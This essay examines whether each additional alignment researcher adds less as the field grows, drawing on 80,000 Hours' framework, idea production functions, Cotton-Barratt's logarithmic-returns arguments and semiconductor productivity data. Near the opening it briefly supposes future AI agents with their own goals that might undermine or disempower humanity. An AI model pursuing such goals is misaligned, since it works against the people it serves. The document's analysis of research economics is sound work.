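# Do the marginal returns to alignment research fall as more researchers join?

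## What it means for the returns to research to fall

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers train language models to behave well in situations that no instruction covers, test them for deception, and examine the inside of neural networks to learn why a model gave a particular answer. Some of this work concerns products already on the market, but much of the worry is about future systems. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by 80,000 Hours, describes AI agents much smarter than people, with goals of their own, that might undermine human interests or disempower humanity.

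80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, estimates that only a few thousand people concentrate on the most serious risks from advanced AI, a count that includes more than alignment researchers. It concludes that each additional person can make a bigger difference there than in a more popular cause. If newcomers add much because the field is small, they should add less as it grows. By the usual estimate, each newcomer adds half as much when the field is twice as large.

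### The formula behind the argument

The reckoning comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which splits the good that one more person does into three factors:

- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

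Multiplying the three factors cancels the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra person. This is the marginal return, which is the extra progress from one more researcher with everything else held fixed, valued here by the good it does.

The formula holds whether returns rise, fall or stay constant, because its middle terms cancel. It would hold even in a field where the thousandth researcher achieved ten times as much as the first. A commenter on the forum post *A cause can be too neglected* wrote that the framework "remains true by definition no matter what", except for a wholly new cause, where adding the first person is an infinite percentage increase and the arithmetic breaks down.

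Neglectedness falls as a field grows only because each new person adds a smaller percentage to it. One more person increases a field of 1,000 by 0.1% and a field of 2,000 by 0.05%. Whether the person joining the larger field does less good depends on solvability, which 80,000 Hours first scored qualitatively and later redefined as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

If doubling a hypothetical field of 1,000 people would solve 5% of the problem, the newcomers would each solve 0.005% on average. Once the field has grown to 4,000, the next doubling takes 4,000 newcomers. If that doubling also solves 5%, each newcomer contributes an average of 0.00125%, a quarter of the earlier figure. If it solves 20%, which the formula also allows, each contributes 0.005%, and the return per newcomer has not fallen.

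The claim that returns fall depends on the assumption that solvability stays constant. Write p for the share of the problem solved, R for total resources to date and k for a constant. If each doubling of R solves the same share of the problem, then p grows as k × ln R, and one more unit of R adds k/R. These returns are logarithmic, and the marginal return halves each time R doubles. Anyone who treats today's solvability as fixed and lets neglectedness decline as the field grows has assumed this curve, perhaps without noticing. The scoring table on the framework page makes this assumption easy to make. A field that grows from 100 full-time staff to 1,000 loses two points for neglectedness, and two points represent a factor of ten in the value of joining.

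80,000 Hours states the assumption in words, saying that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically" because people take the best opportunities first. It allows that returns may increase at very small scales and within single organisations.

Another forum post, *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, proposes a simpler approach, using a single curve to show how much of a problem the next dollar solves at each level of spending. The amount already spent is a position on that curve. The post's example is AI risk, which might have offered the most good per dollar in 2013 and less after OpenAI's money arrived. Curves can differ greatly between problems, so the next dollar may still do more good in the more crowded one. Comparing the small number of people working on AI risk with the staff of a large health agency therefore proves little by itself about where the next dollar should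 go. Whether returns to alignment research fall depends on the slope of alignment's own curve.

### Four reasons why a newcomer might add less

Crowding arises among people who work at the same time. Two teams may build the same test for deception, or forty researchers may queue for one computing cluster, and the field gets less than the sum of what each could have done alone. Economists call this "stepping on toes". It would ease at once if half the researchers left. Crowding probably also depends on how quickly research grows. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of research effort in American industries, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) expect more duplication when research doubles within a year than when it doubles gradually. They also mention the opposite of crowding, a possibility they credit to the economist Michael Kremer, in which people in a larger group help one another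 so much that each becomes more productive.

Depletion lowers returns over time because researchers solve the easier problems first. The remaining problems are harder for everyone, even a scientist working alone in the field, so halving the number of researchers would not make them easier.

Average ability may also fall as a field grows, if the most able people enter early and those who join later produce less. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, combined a model in which workers choose whether to become researchers with data on earnings, and concluded that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. They attribute a substantial part of the long decline in research productivity (progress divided by research effort) to this change in who does research. They call the effect transitional because it comes from the expansion of the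 research workforce and may end when the expansion does. A fall of this kind matters less than it seems to somebody deciding whether to join a field, because it lowers the typical newcomer's contribution without lowering what that particular person would contribute.

Finally, progress may continue at the same pace but become less valuable. A footnote in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* gives the example of a problem where solving the first percent brings 100 units of benefit and solving the fiftieth brings 10. The 80,000 Hours formula has no obvious way to represent this, because people usually treat scale as one fixed number. In alignment, further progress could just as well become more valuable. If an AI system that is almost reliable is still dangerous, most of the benefit comes from solving the last part of the problem.

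Whether a field appears to be in decline can depend on how its output is measured. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms get more patents per unit of research input than they used to, but that firms' growth has declined after accounting for their patents. This shows that the final benefit of research can decline without a decline in discovery. It is not evidence that each patent has lost value, since the link between patents and productivity growth held fairly steady.

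### The idea production function

Economists put crowding and depletion into one equation, which they call an idea production function:

dA/dt = α × S^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of past discoveries, or the level of a technology, and dA/dt is how much A increases per year. S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the general level of productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) governs crowding. Researchers duplicate or hinder one another's work if λ is below 1 and help one another if it is above 1. The exponent φ (phi) governs depletion. Past discoveries make new ones harder if φ is negative, have no effect on their pace if it is zero, and speed them up if it is positive.

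The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995, but many papers write it for percentage growth instead. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a version in which the growth rate of A is proportional to S^λ × A^(−β). Multiplying both sides by A gives the equation above, with φ equal to 1 − β, so a β of 0.2 corresponds to a φ of 0.8.

The ability of entrants affects how S is counted but has no exponent of its own. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get a number of "effective researchers", reasoning that a less talented researcher earns less and so counts for less. Erdil and colleagues, citing Ekerdt and Wu, caution that this correction may still miss a gap between the newest researcher and the average one. The value of progress has no exponent either, because the equation leaves out how much good a unit of A does.

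To find the marginal return to researchers, hold A fixed and differentiate with respect to S:

marginal return = α × λ × S^(λ − 1) × A^φ

Doubling S multiplies the flow of progress by 2^λ and the marginal return by 2^(λ − 1). Three values of λ give three quite different fields:

| λ | Flow of progress after researchers double | Marginal return after researchers double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | × 1.68 | × 0.84 |
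| 1 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 1.2 | × 2.30 | × 1.15 |

Suppose 1,000 researchers produce 100 units of progress a year. If λ is 0.75, a second thousand raises the total to 168 units, and the next person to join adds about 0.063 units a year, compared with 0.075 before the expansion. This loss is much smaller than the halving that the neglectedness argument predicts. If λ is 1.2, the total reaches 230 and a newcomer's contribution rises from 0.12 to about 0.14, so the field has increasing returns to the number of researchers.

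Bloom and colleagues see no consensus on the value of λ. They use λ = 1 as their main case and 3/4 as a robustness check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adopts 3/4 from them as a working assumption, so the number has become a convention even though it was never much of an estimate. Erdil and colleagues report some evidence for a λ below 1, a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. They also report a companion analysis that found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas.

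But λ is hard to measure. Erdil and his co-authors note that in many data sets, no measure of research effort fits progress significantly better than a model with λ at zero, in which researchers make no difference. Nobody believes that model, so the failure to rule it out shows how little can be learned about λ from the data. Part of the difficulty is deciding whom to count. For a chess program, the relevant researchers might be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one. Progress may also come from more computing power or from a neighbouring discipline, which a count of researchers leaves out.

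### The logarithm of what?

With logarithmic returns, by contrast, the benefit grows as k × ln E, where E is total effort to date in researcher-years, and one more researcher-year adds k/E. That amount depends on all the work done so far, not on how many people are working this year. There is therefore no crowding at any given moment, and doubling the staff today doubles today's progress. The marginal return falls only as E grows. In a field with 5,000 researcher-years behind it, 1,000 people would take five years to halve the marginal return, and 2,000 people would take two and a half.

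So if returns are logarithmic in total effort to date, marginal returns fall only because of depletion. The framework page, however, scores neglectedness by current staff and annual spending. These are adequate substitutes for total effort in a field that has long grown by a steady percentage each year, because total effort and current staff then grow in proportion. They are misleading after a sudden influx, when headcount may have doubled but total effort has barely changed.

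In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a second logarithmic curve, in which returns fall because of crowding rather than depletion. The growth rate of technology is proportional to ln S, where S is the number of researchers now at work. Doubling that number immediately halves the marginal return. If the number later fell back to its old level, the marginal return would recover, which would never happen under depletion. Whether it matters for a prospective alignment researcher to join early therefore depends on which curve applies.

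### Averages, units and what a record can show

Most published figures are averages. Research productivity is total progress divided by total effort, but a newcomer wants to know the marginal return, which is how much one more person would add. In the idea production function, the average return is α × S^(λ − 1) × A^φ, and the marginal return is λ times that. If λ is 0.75, a newcomer adds three quarters of what the average researcher produces.

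Real fields can depart from this pattern. If ten founders each produce 10 units a year and every later recruit produces 4, average output is 10 with only the founders, 7 with twenty people and 5.5 with forty. A historian would report a steep decline from these averages, although the marginal return has been 4 since the eleventh person joined.

S and A also usually rise together in long historical records, so a falling average may come from crowding, depletion or both, and we cannot tell which from the average alone. In their main case, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which assumes no crowding, so the whole decline is attributed to growing difficulty. When they instead set λ to 3/4, part of the decline is attributed to crowding, but the rest is still substantial in nearly all their cases.

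Whether returns fall depends just as much on the units. Suppose a fixed team improves a technology by 10 units every year. That is 10% growth when the technology is at 100 units and 5% when it is at 200. Measured in percentages, the team's research productivity has halved, even though it still adds 10 units a year. Bloom and colleagues use percentages, reasonably, because economic growth compounds, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" When φ is between 0 and 1, a fixed number of researchers adds more units each year but achieves a lower percentage growth rate.

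Alignment has no agreed unit of either sort. But the 80,000 Hours formula measures progress in shares of one problem, and a share of a fixed whole behaves like a fixed unit. A fall in the percentage growth that each researcher produces, in computer chips or any other field, therefore cannot be applied directly to the argument about neglectedness.

Long records from semiconductors, farming and medicine can show how far average productivity falls as researchers and discoveries accumulate together. A sudden arrival of scientists shows crowding more clearly, because it changes the number of researchers, S, before the stock of discoveries, A, has moved far. Evidence on shared tools and AI agents can show whether new inputs raise what each researcher adds. The history of alignment research by humans can show how quickly effort has grown and whether output has kept pace.

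## The argument for logarithmic returns

80,000 Hours expects logarithmic returns because people take the best opportunities first. That explains why marginal returns fall, but not why they should halve with each doubling of total effort rather than fall by a tenth or nine tenths. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for the halving in a series of essays in 2014 and 2015. He gave one argument for a single problem of unknown difficulty and another for a whole field whose problems differ greatly in difficulty.

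### A single problem of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt points out that we cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or to write down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people could estimate the cost fairly well.

The essay gives each problem a threshold, D. Once people have put in D units of work they have solved the problem completely, and until then they have nothing. Someone with very little idea of D might put no more than a 30% chance on any tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years. A simple way to represent this ignorance is to give every doubling the same probability, so that D is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 as between 10,000 and 20,000. Such a distribution needs a lowest plausible difficulty,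 x, and a highest, y, because the probabilities would otherwise add up to more than 100%. Between those limits:

chance of solving the problem within z units = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Differentiating with respect to z gives the chance that the next unit of work solves it:

marginal chance = k/z, where k = 1 ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of effort within that range has the same 7.5% chance of solving it. One more researcher-year then has about a 0.054% chance of solving the problem after 200 researcher-years of work, and a tenth of that chance after 2,000.

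Those are the odds before anyone starts. If 1,000 researcher-years pass without success, D must be above 1,000, which rules out half of the original range on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success in the next researcher-year is then 0.022%, twice the initial estimate. In general, the chance after z researcher-years without success is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)), which falls more slowly than k/z. Between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years, it falls by a factor of five, although effort rises tenfold. Past about 37,000 it rises, because the solution has to arrive by 100,000.

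Few people would believe in such a sharp upper limit. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and a long tail of very high difficulties. The marginal chance is then α/z, where the constant α depends on how thick the tail is. This chance halves exactly each time the failed effort doubles.

The chance that the next unit of work solves the problem falls because a long record of failure is a reason to think the problem is hard, not because the easy parts have run out. The thousandth unit is as necessary as the first. Knowing more about the problem would therefore change the curve. If a project includes 1,000 units of routine work as well as a part of unknown difficulty, D cannot be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. If a slow, repetitive method is sure to work after 100,000 units, the returns are roughly logarithmic for a while and then jump near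 100,000.

### What the chance is worth

In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt used this chance to estimate the value of spending now. Suppose one funder pays for all the work on a problem and must choose between spending a dollar on research this year and spending it next year. Total research by the end of next year is the same either way, but spending now adds a k/z chance that the solution comes a year sooner. If having the solution for that year is worth B, the expected gain is kB/z. Waiting earns a year's interest instead, so the funder should keep spending until kB/z falls to the interest rate. With interest at 3% and k at 1/15, that happens when z, the total spending to date, is about twice the yearly benefit of a solution.

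In kB/z, B is the scale of the problem, 1/z is its neglectedness and k is its solvability, which are the three factors that 80,000 Hours multiplies together. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce those factors and took the match as some evidence that they are robust. This evidence is weak, because treating solvability as constant while a field grows amounts to assuming a logarithmic curve.

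Most problems have many funders. When the others carry on regardless, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is annual spending, in dollars, at the time the solution arrives. If spending grows at a steady rate and the difficulty is log-uniform above the present total, the growth rate cancels out and leaves approximately:

benefit per dollar = p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

R is now current annual spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each dollar brings 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit. His inputs were rough guesses, and he concluded only that the world might be spending far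 too little on fusion and that a more careful estimate could be worthwhile.

The fusion formula divides by one year's spending because it compares an extra dollar with no extra dollar. The formula kB/z divides by all spending to date because the sole funder was choosing between a dollar now and a dollar next year. In a field that grows at a steady rate, the return halves under either formula each time spending doubles.

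The $22 estimate depends only weakly on the problem's difficulty, which is the hardest input to guess. If an even chance of success required 10,000 times today's total spending, the benefit would still be about $11 per dollar. Cotton-Barratt argued that difficulty can seldom change the final answer by much more than a factor of ten, because it enters the calculation through a logarithm. Solvability should therefore matter less than scale or neglectedness when people compare problems.

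We can reach the same conclusion by counting doublings. Suppose one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving a typical problem. If another problem were ten times as solvable, one doubling would almost certainly solve it, and important problems that easy rarely stay unsolved. If it were a tenth as solvable, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, would give only about a 10% chance. Few problems that people take seriously are that hard, though some are, such as building a perpetual motion machine, which is probably impossible, or travelling to other stars, which won't happen soon whatever anyone spends next year. This argument assumes logarithmic returns, so it isn't evidence for them.

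### A field of many problems

People benefit as each problem in a research field is solved, so the returns need not depend on reaching one uncertain threshold. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of a field's problems range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems bring no more benefit, on average, than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

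Such a field might have ten problems that take 1 unit of work each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest finish the first group after 10 units of work, and the next three groups take another 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before and brings the same benefit. If we fill in the gaps with problems of intermediate difficulty, each doubling of total work also brings roughly the same benefit.

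Researchers would work in this order if they knew how hard each problem was but not what it was worth. If they knew both, they would start with the problems that had the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. As long as benefits vary less than difficulties, these ratios also range over several orders of magnitude, and the returns are again roughly logarithmic. Researchers who knew neither might work on every problem in parallel, with equal effort on each. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expects their results to fall between those of researchers who know both and those of researchers who know neither.

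He tried the parallel method in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit of work and each of the others takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest takes 125 units and the whole set about 2,600. After 200 units of effort the researchers have solved 16 problems, and after 1,000 they have solved 58. Over that stretch the marginal return falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, whereas under a logarithmic curve it would fall to a fifth. The match is closer when researchers take the same problems one at a time, easiest first:

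| Growth in total effort | Logarithmic curve | Easiest first | All in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 1,000 units | 20% | 22% | about 25% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 units | 50% | 50% | about 71% |

*Marginal return after the growth in effort, as a share of its level before.*

Returns under the parallel method depart from the logarithm because each solved problem frees effort for the remaining ones. With 200 problems instead of 100, the departure almost disappears, and the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Cotton-Barratt doubts that real fields behave like the smaller example, since more work in a field usually raises more questions, though he says the classification of finite simple groups, a large but limited task in mathematics, may have been an exception.

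The spread of difficulties matters more than the order of work. If the problems take 1 unit of effort, 2 units, 3 units and so on, the first ten take 55 units and the first twenty take 210, so solving twice as many takes about four times the effort. The benefit then grows with the square root of total effort, and doubling the effort reduces the marginal return to 71% of its former level, instead of to half as with logarithmic returns. If harder problems are also more valuable, returns fall more slowly still, and if benefit rises in proportion to difficulty, they do not fall at all. It is therefore a strong assumption that benefit and difficulty are unrelated in alignment, where the hardest problems may matter most.

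Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field. It also fails when one discovery outweighs all the others, because total benefit jumps when that discovery is made. For such a field, he suggests going back to the model of a single problem.

### How well past research fits

A companion essay by Cotton-Barratt (2015), *The law of logarithmic returns*, looked for the same pattern in drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, an overview of the series, uses these examples to claim only that a logarithm is often reasonable "as a first approximation".

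These examples can hardly support a stronger claim. An experience curve relates a product's cost to the number of units firms have made, so it reflects practice in manufacturing as well as research. Quality of life depends on many things besides research. Drug approvals are more relevant, and Scannell reports that approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, before a modest uptick. But a curve other than a logarithm could also produce that decline.

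A logarithmic fit can also easily appear when research effort has no effect on results. If effort grows by a steady percentage each year, the running total of anything that happens at a constant yearly rate will rise with the logarithm of total effort. For example, if astronomers' working hours grew this way, the number of solar eclipses to date would rise with the logarithm of their total hours, even though astronomers don't cause eclipses.

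Better evidence comes from an older, independent version of the law, which the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed in *Scientific Progress* (1978). *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested it against publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data agreed with the principle except in the early phases of the two disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. The ratio between growth in the number of researchers and growth in the number of first-rate contributors also fluctuated widely.

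The higher the standard of quality, the more slowly measured output grew, whereas counts of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed constant or even increasing returns. Judging returns by the number of first-rate contributors has a weakness, because reputation depends partly on rank. Historians may remember only a limited number of great mathematicians per decade, however much good mathematics people produce.

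Funders do not always assume logarithmic returns either. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. But in 2021 it assumed that marginal returns fall more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends charities. It took the marginal return to be proportional to spending raised to the power −0.375, so that doubling spending reduces it by 23%. *Diminishing returns*, a short reference entry, records a dissent by Michael Dickens, who argues that the returns to work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) show no detectable decline. In a field with no agreed measure of output, a real decline could easily go undetected.

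### Funders who already follow the returns

Even if returns fall within every field, a small field may not be a good one to join. Suppose all funders share the same values and know how much good the next dollar does in each cause. They will move money from causes with low marginal returns to causes with high ones until the returns are equal. Neglectedness is then unrelated to marginal return among the causes that receive money. The causes that receive nothing have lower returns, because funders would otherwise have moved money to them.

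If two causes have logarithmic returns and one is ten times as promising as the other at any given level of spending, well-informed funders would put $10 million into the first for every $1 million they put into the second. The second cause would be ten times as neglected, but the next dollar would do the same good in both. Doubling the money going to the first cause would still halve its marginal return. So this objection concerns comparisons between fields and doesn't dispute the decline within each field. It even depends on that decline, since without it funders would have no reason to divide their money.

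Real funders are less well informed than these, and many do not share the values of the person making the comparison. A funder who gives little weight to future generations will spend little on threats to them, however good the opportunities are. A very new field may lack money only because nobody has looked at it. So a field's small size counts in its favour when something other than poor prospects explains it. A newcomer to alignment would need to know why the field was small before inferring much from the number of people in it.

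### Slow starts in new fields

Returns may also rise before they fall. According to *A cause can be too neglected*, the first people to work on a problem have no mentors or body of knowledge to build on, and they must win support for a cause that others have never heard of. The discussion below the post quotes Will MacAskill as saying, "It's actually an S curve". He said that if people suddenly took up the risks from AI after nobody had ever invested in them, they would not know what to do, so returns would rise while they worked out where they could contribute. The discussion also quotes Caspar Oesterheld, who suggests that the first $10,000 in most areas probably goes on setting priorities, organising, and projects that later prove to be poor choices.

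Benjamin Todd makes a similar argument about small charities. Someone working alone must do everything, while a larger staff can specialise and share fixed costs such as legal registration, so the fifth employee may easily add more than the fourth.

The length of the rising stretch depends on what people can borrow from elsewhere. A commenter suggested that campaigners for bait fish could draw on the experience of other animal charities. The post's author partly agreed, replying that legislative work would transfer but campaigns against public-facing companies would not. The commenter also noted that a small investment may be used up by set-up costs, while a large one covers them and goes on to earn the higher returns that follow. Todd's argument is about single organisations, and a field's overall returns can fall even while each new organisation in it passes through a stage of rising returns.

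Wagner-Döbler's early phases give the S-curve only a little support, because returns under a square-root law fall more slowly than under a logarithm but still fall from the start. For AI risk, MacAskill thought that people had already built the infrastructure, which would put the field past its slow start. A commenter disagreed in 2021, arguing that AI safety research was at the far left of the curve because nobody was yet building anything like dangerous AI and papers served only to inform more papers. That reason has since weakened, because researchers can now study deception and other misbehaviour in capable models that people use.

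### Problems that pay nothing until someone solves them

Some problems bring no benefit until they are fully solved. A vaccine that almost works, for example, may save nobody. Every piece of the solution to such a problem is equally necessary, so it seems wrong to say that the early work achieved more than the late work. Alignment could be such a problem if any remaining flaw in a powerful AI system would be enough to cause a disaster.

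Cotton-Barratt's first argument already assumes this kind of problem, where all the benefit comes at D and none before it. The marginal chance of success is still k/z because nobody knows where D is. Averaged over D's possible locations, the sudden step becomes a smooth curve with diminishing returns. A comment on *Concave and convex altruism*, a post about rising and falling returns, makes the more general point that uncertainty about the cost of an all-or-nothing project gives it diminishing expected returns.

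This reply fails when people know roughly how hard the problem is. If everyone knows that D is 1,000 and work will continue until it is done, an extra unit of work brings the solution forward by an amount that depends on how fast others are working near the end, not on how much they have done so far. Returns can also rise when people know that a small effort cannot succeed. When covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Going from $1 million to $2 million could not have supplied billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a large difference. The marginal chance of success is high only where total effort is close to the likely values of D. Someone who is sure that alignment will take at least 100,000 researcher-years should therefore expect returns to rise as total effort approaches that figure.

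### Deadlines and the case for working early

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) considers problems that people must solve before a deadline. The chance that one extra researcher-year makes the difference is then k/x, where k is a constant and x is all the work done before the deadline, including future work. Suppose a field has 5,000 researcher-years behind it and will add 45,000 more before the deadline. One extra researcher-year has a chance of k/50,000, a tenth of what the field's present size would suggest. Joining a field while it is small therefore has little advantage if the field will be large well before the deadline. If the amount of work needed is known, the extra year helps only if it brings the total up to that amount by the deadline.

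By the same reasoning, work aimed at an early deadline is worth more, because fewer people will have time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt used estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to compare safety work for a world in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Their median estimate was that early arrival is 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But they expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work in total, and they judged present work 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the late one, because the early problem's details are easier to foresee. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so by these estimates, extra work on the early problem is about three times as valuable.

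That model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same benefit whenever the deadline falls, so the early problem has less of an advantage. Under this assumption, work on the late problem came out about 50% more valuable.

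He expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival. The comparison relied on estimates from only five to eight people, whose figures for how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times. At the low end of that range, even the first model favours the late problem.

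## Semiconductors: eighteen times the research for the same rate of progress

The arguments for logarithmic returns rest on assumptions about how the difficulty of problems varies. We can check these arguments against four decades of history in computer chips, where progress is easy to count. From 1971, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that carry out its calculations) about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

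The 18-fold fall is an average, with progress measured in percentages, over a period in which the number of researchers and the stock of past discoveries both grew. It therefore does not establish that each newcomer to a growing field must achieve less than the one before.

### Growth per effective researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. A firm that spends $100 million when the wage is $50,000 has 2,000 effective researchers. If the wage doubles and the firm spends $200 million, it still has 2,000. Dividing growth by unadjusted spending would make the firm's research productivity seem to halve, even though the same people were achieving the same growth. Adjusting spending only for consumer prices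 would leave part of this error, because wages rise faster than prices as an economy grows.

The number of effective researchers is how many people the whole budget could have paid for. Some of that money buys equipment and materials, so the laboratories may employ far fewer.

For the wage, Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This may understate how fast the price of talent rose, since the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried two alternatives. When they let the wage grow one percentage point a year faster, chip research productivity fell by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%. When they used national income per person as the wage, it fell by 5.6% a year. At those rates, productivity still falls by a factor of 11 or 12 over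 43 years.

### The chip figures

Doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues assume that density grew at this rate throughout, so the whole change in research productivity comes from the change in effort. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

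The answer depends heavily on which spending counts as research on chip density:

| Research spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Each firm's spending × semiconductors' share of its patents | 8-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold |
| All spending by chip specialists, with conglomerates and some newer firms at reduced weight | 26-fold |
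| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold |
| Intel and AMD, weighted by patents | 352-fold |

The 8-fold estimate is low because it leaves out most of what Intel spent in later years. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. The figures for Intel alone, such as the 347-fold rise, are high mostly because Intel was a young company in 1971, doing 0.4% of the industry's research, and then grew very large. That makes them a poor measure of how much harder the industry's problems became.

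These alternatives come from the 2017 working paper. Bloom and colleagues kept the main result in the version published in 2020, which puts the increase in research effort at "more than 18 times". *A dearth of ideas* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, repeats the 35% and 6.8% rates. A draft circulated in January 2017 had given a 25-fold increase in effort.

Gaps in the early data could exaggerate the rise, so Bloom and colleagues included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. The blog Nintil raised another possibility, that Intel had become bad at research. Intel's research budget is far larger than those of other chip firms, and it grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's grew 2.4-fold. To test this, Nintil dropped Intel, AMD and every other chip designer, keeping only TSMC, which manufactures chips for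 other companies, and the firms that supply equipment. Effective research in this group still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, so Intel alone can't explain the rise.

Research productivity also falls when progress is measured in other ways. The appendix replaces chip density with the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Under the two alternative corrections for wages, research productivity then falls by about 4.5% a year between 1975 and 2011. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* finds that the inflation-adjusted research spending needed to double processing power rose exponentially. The post attributes a small part of this to the rising pay of skilled people and most of it to the difficulty of improving an already very complex technology.

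The pace of progress has been in doubt since 2014. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm found that prices were falling more slowly for memory chips, chips that contract manufacturers make to customers' designs, and Intel's processors, though some evidence on Intel's processors points the other way. Prices also reflect competition and demand, so they are an imperfect guide to density. But if density has grown more slowly while research effort kept rising, research productivity has fallen further than the figures to 2014 suggest.

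### Harder problems or too many researchers?

Bloom and colleagues justify setting λ, the exponent for crowding, to 1 partly by arguing that any other plausible value would change the size of the decline but not its direction. That is a good reason if the question is whether exponential growth takes ever more research, but it doesn't help a prospective researcher, who needs to know λ.

The chip record can't supply it. Effort grew by about 6.8% a year and density by 35%. In the idea production function, growth stays steady under these conditions whenever λ × 6.8 = (1 − φ) × 35, where φ is the exponent for depletion. For any value of λ there is a value of φ that fits:

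| λ | Effect of growing difficulty | Effect of more people working at once | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold fall | 4.2-fold fall | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 8.7-fold fall | 2.1-fold fall | 0.85 |
| 1 | 18-fold fall | none | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 32-fold fall | 1.8-fold rise | 0.77 |

*Four ways to account for the same 18-fold fall in research productivity.*

When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 3/4, the decline due to growing difficulty slows to 5.1% a year, or about a 9-fold fall over the period. If λ is above 1, chip problems became harder than the 18-fold figure implies, but researchers also helped one another more.

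Crowding can't explain the entire fall, because λ would have to be zero, which would mean that the industry gained nothing by multiplying its research 18-fold. Firms that had to compete for customers would hardly have kept paying for the extra research if so.

Some of the effect that the table assigns to difficulty may have causes other than easy discoveries running out. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have moved towards defensive research, which protects a market position without advancing the technology. They also suggest that cuts in basic research may have left firms with less to build on. They cite work by the economist Joseph Zeira showing that firms racing for the same patent can duplicate one another's work even when λ is 1.

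### Fast progress and fast decline

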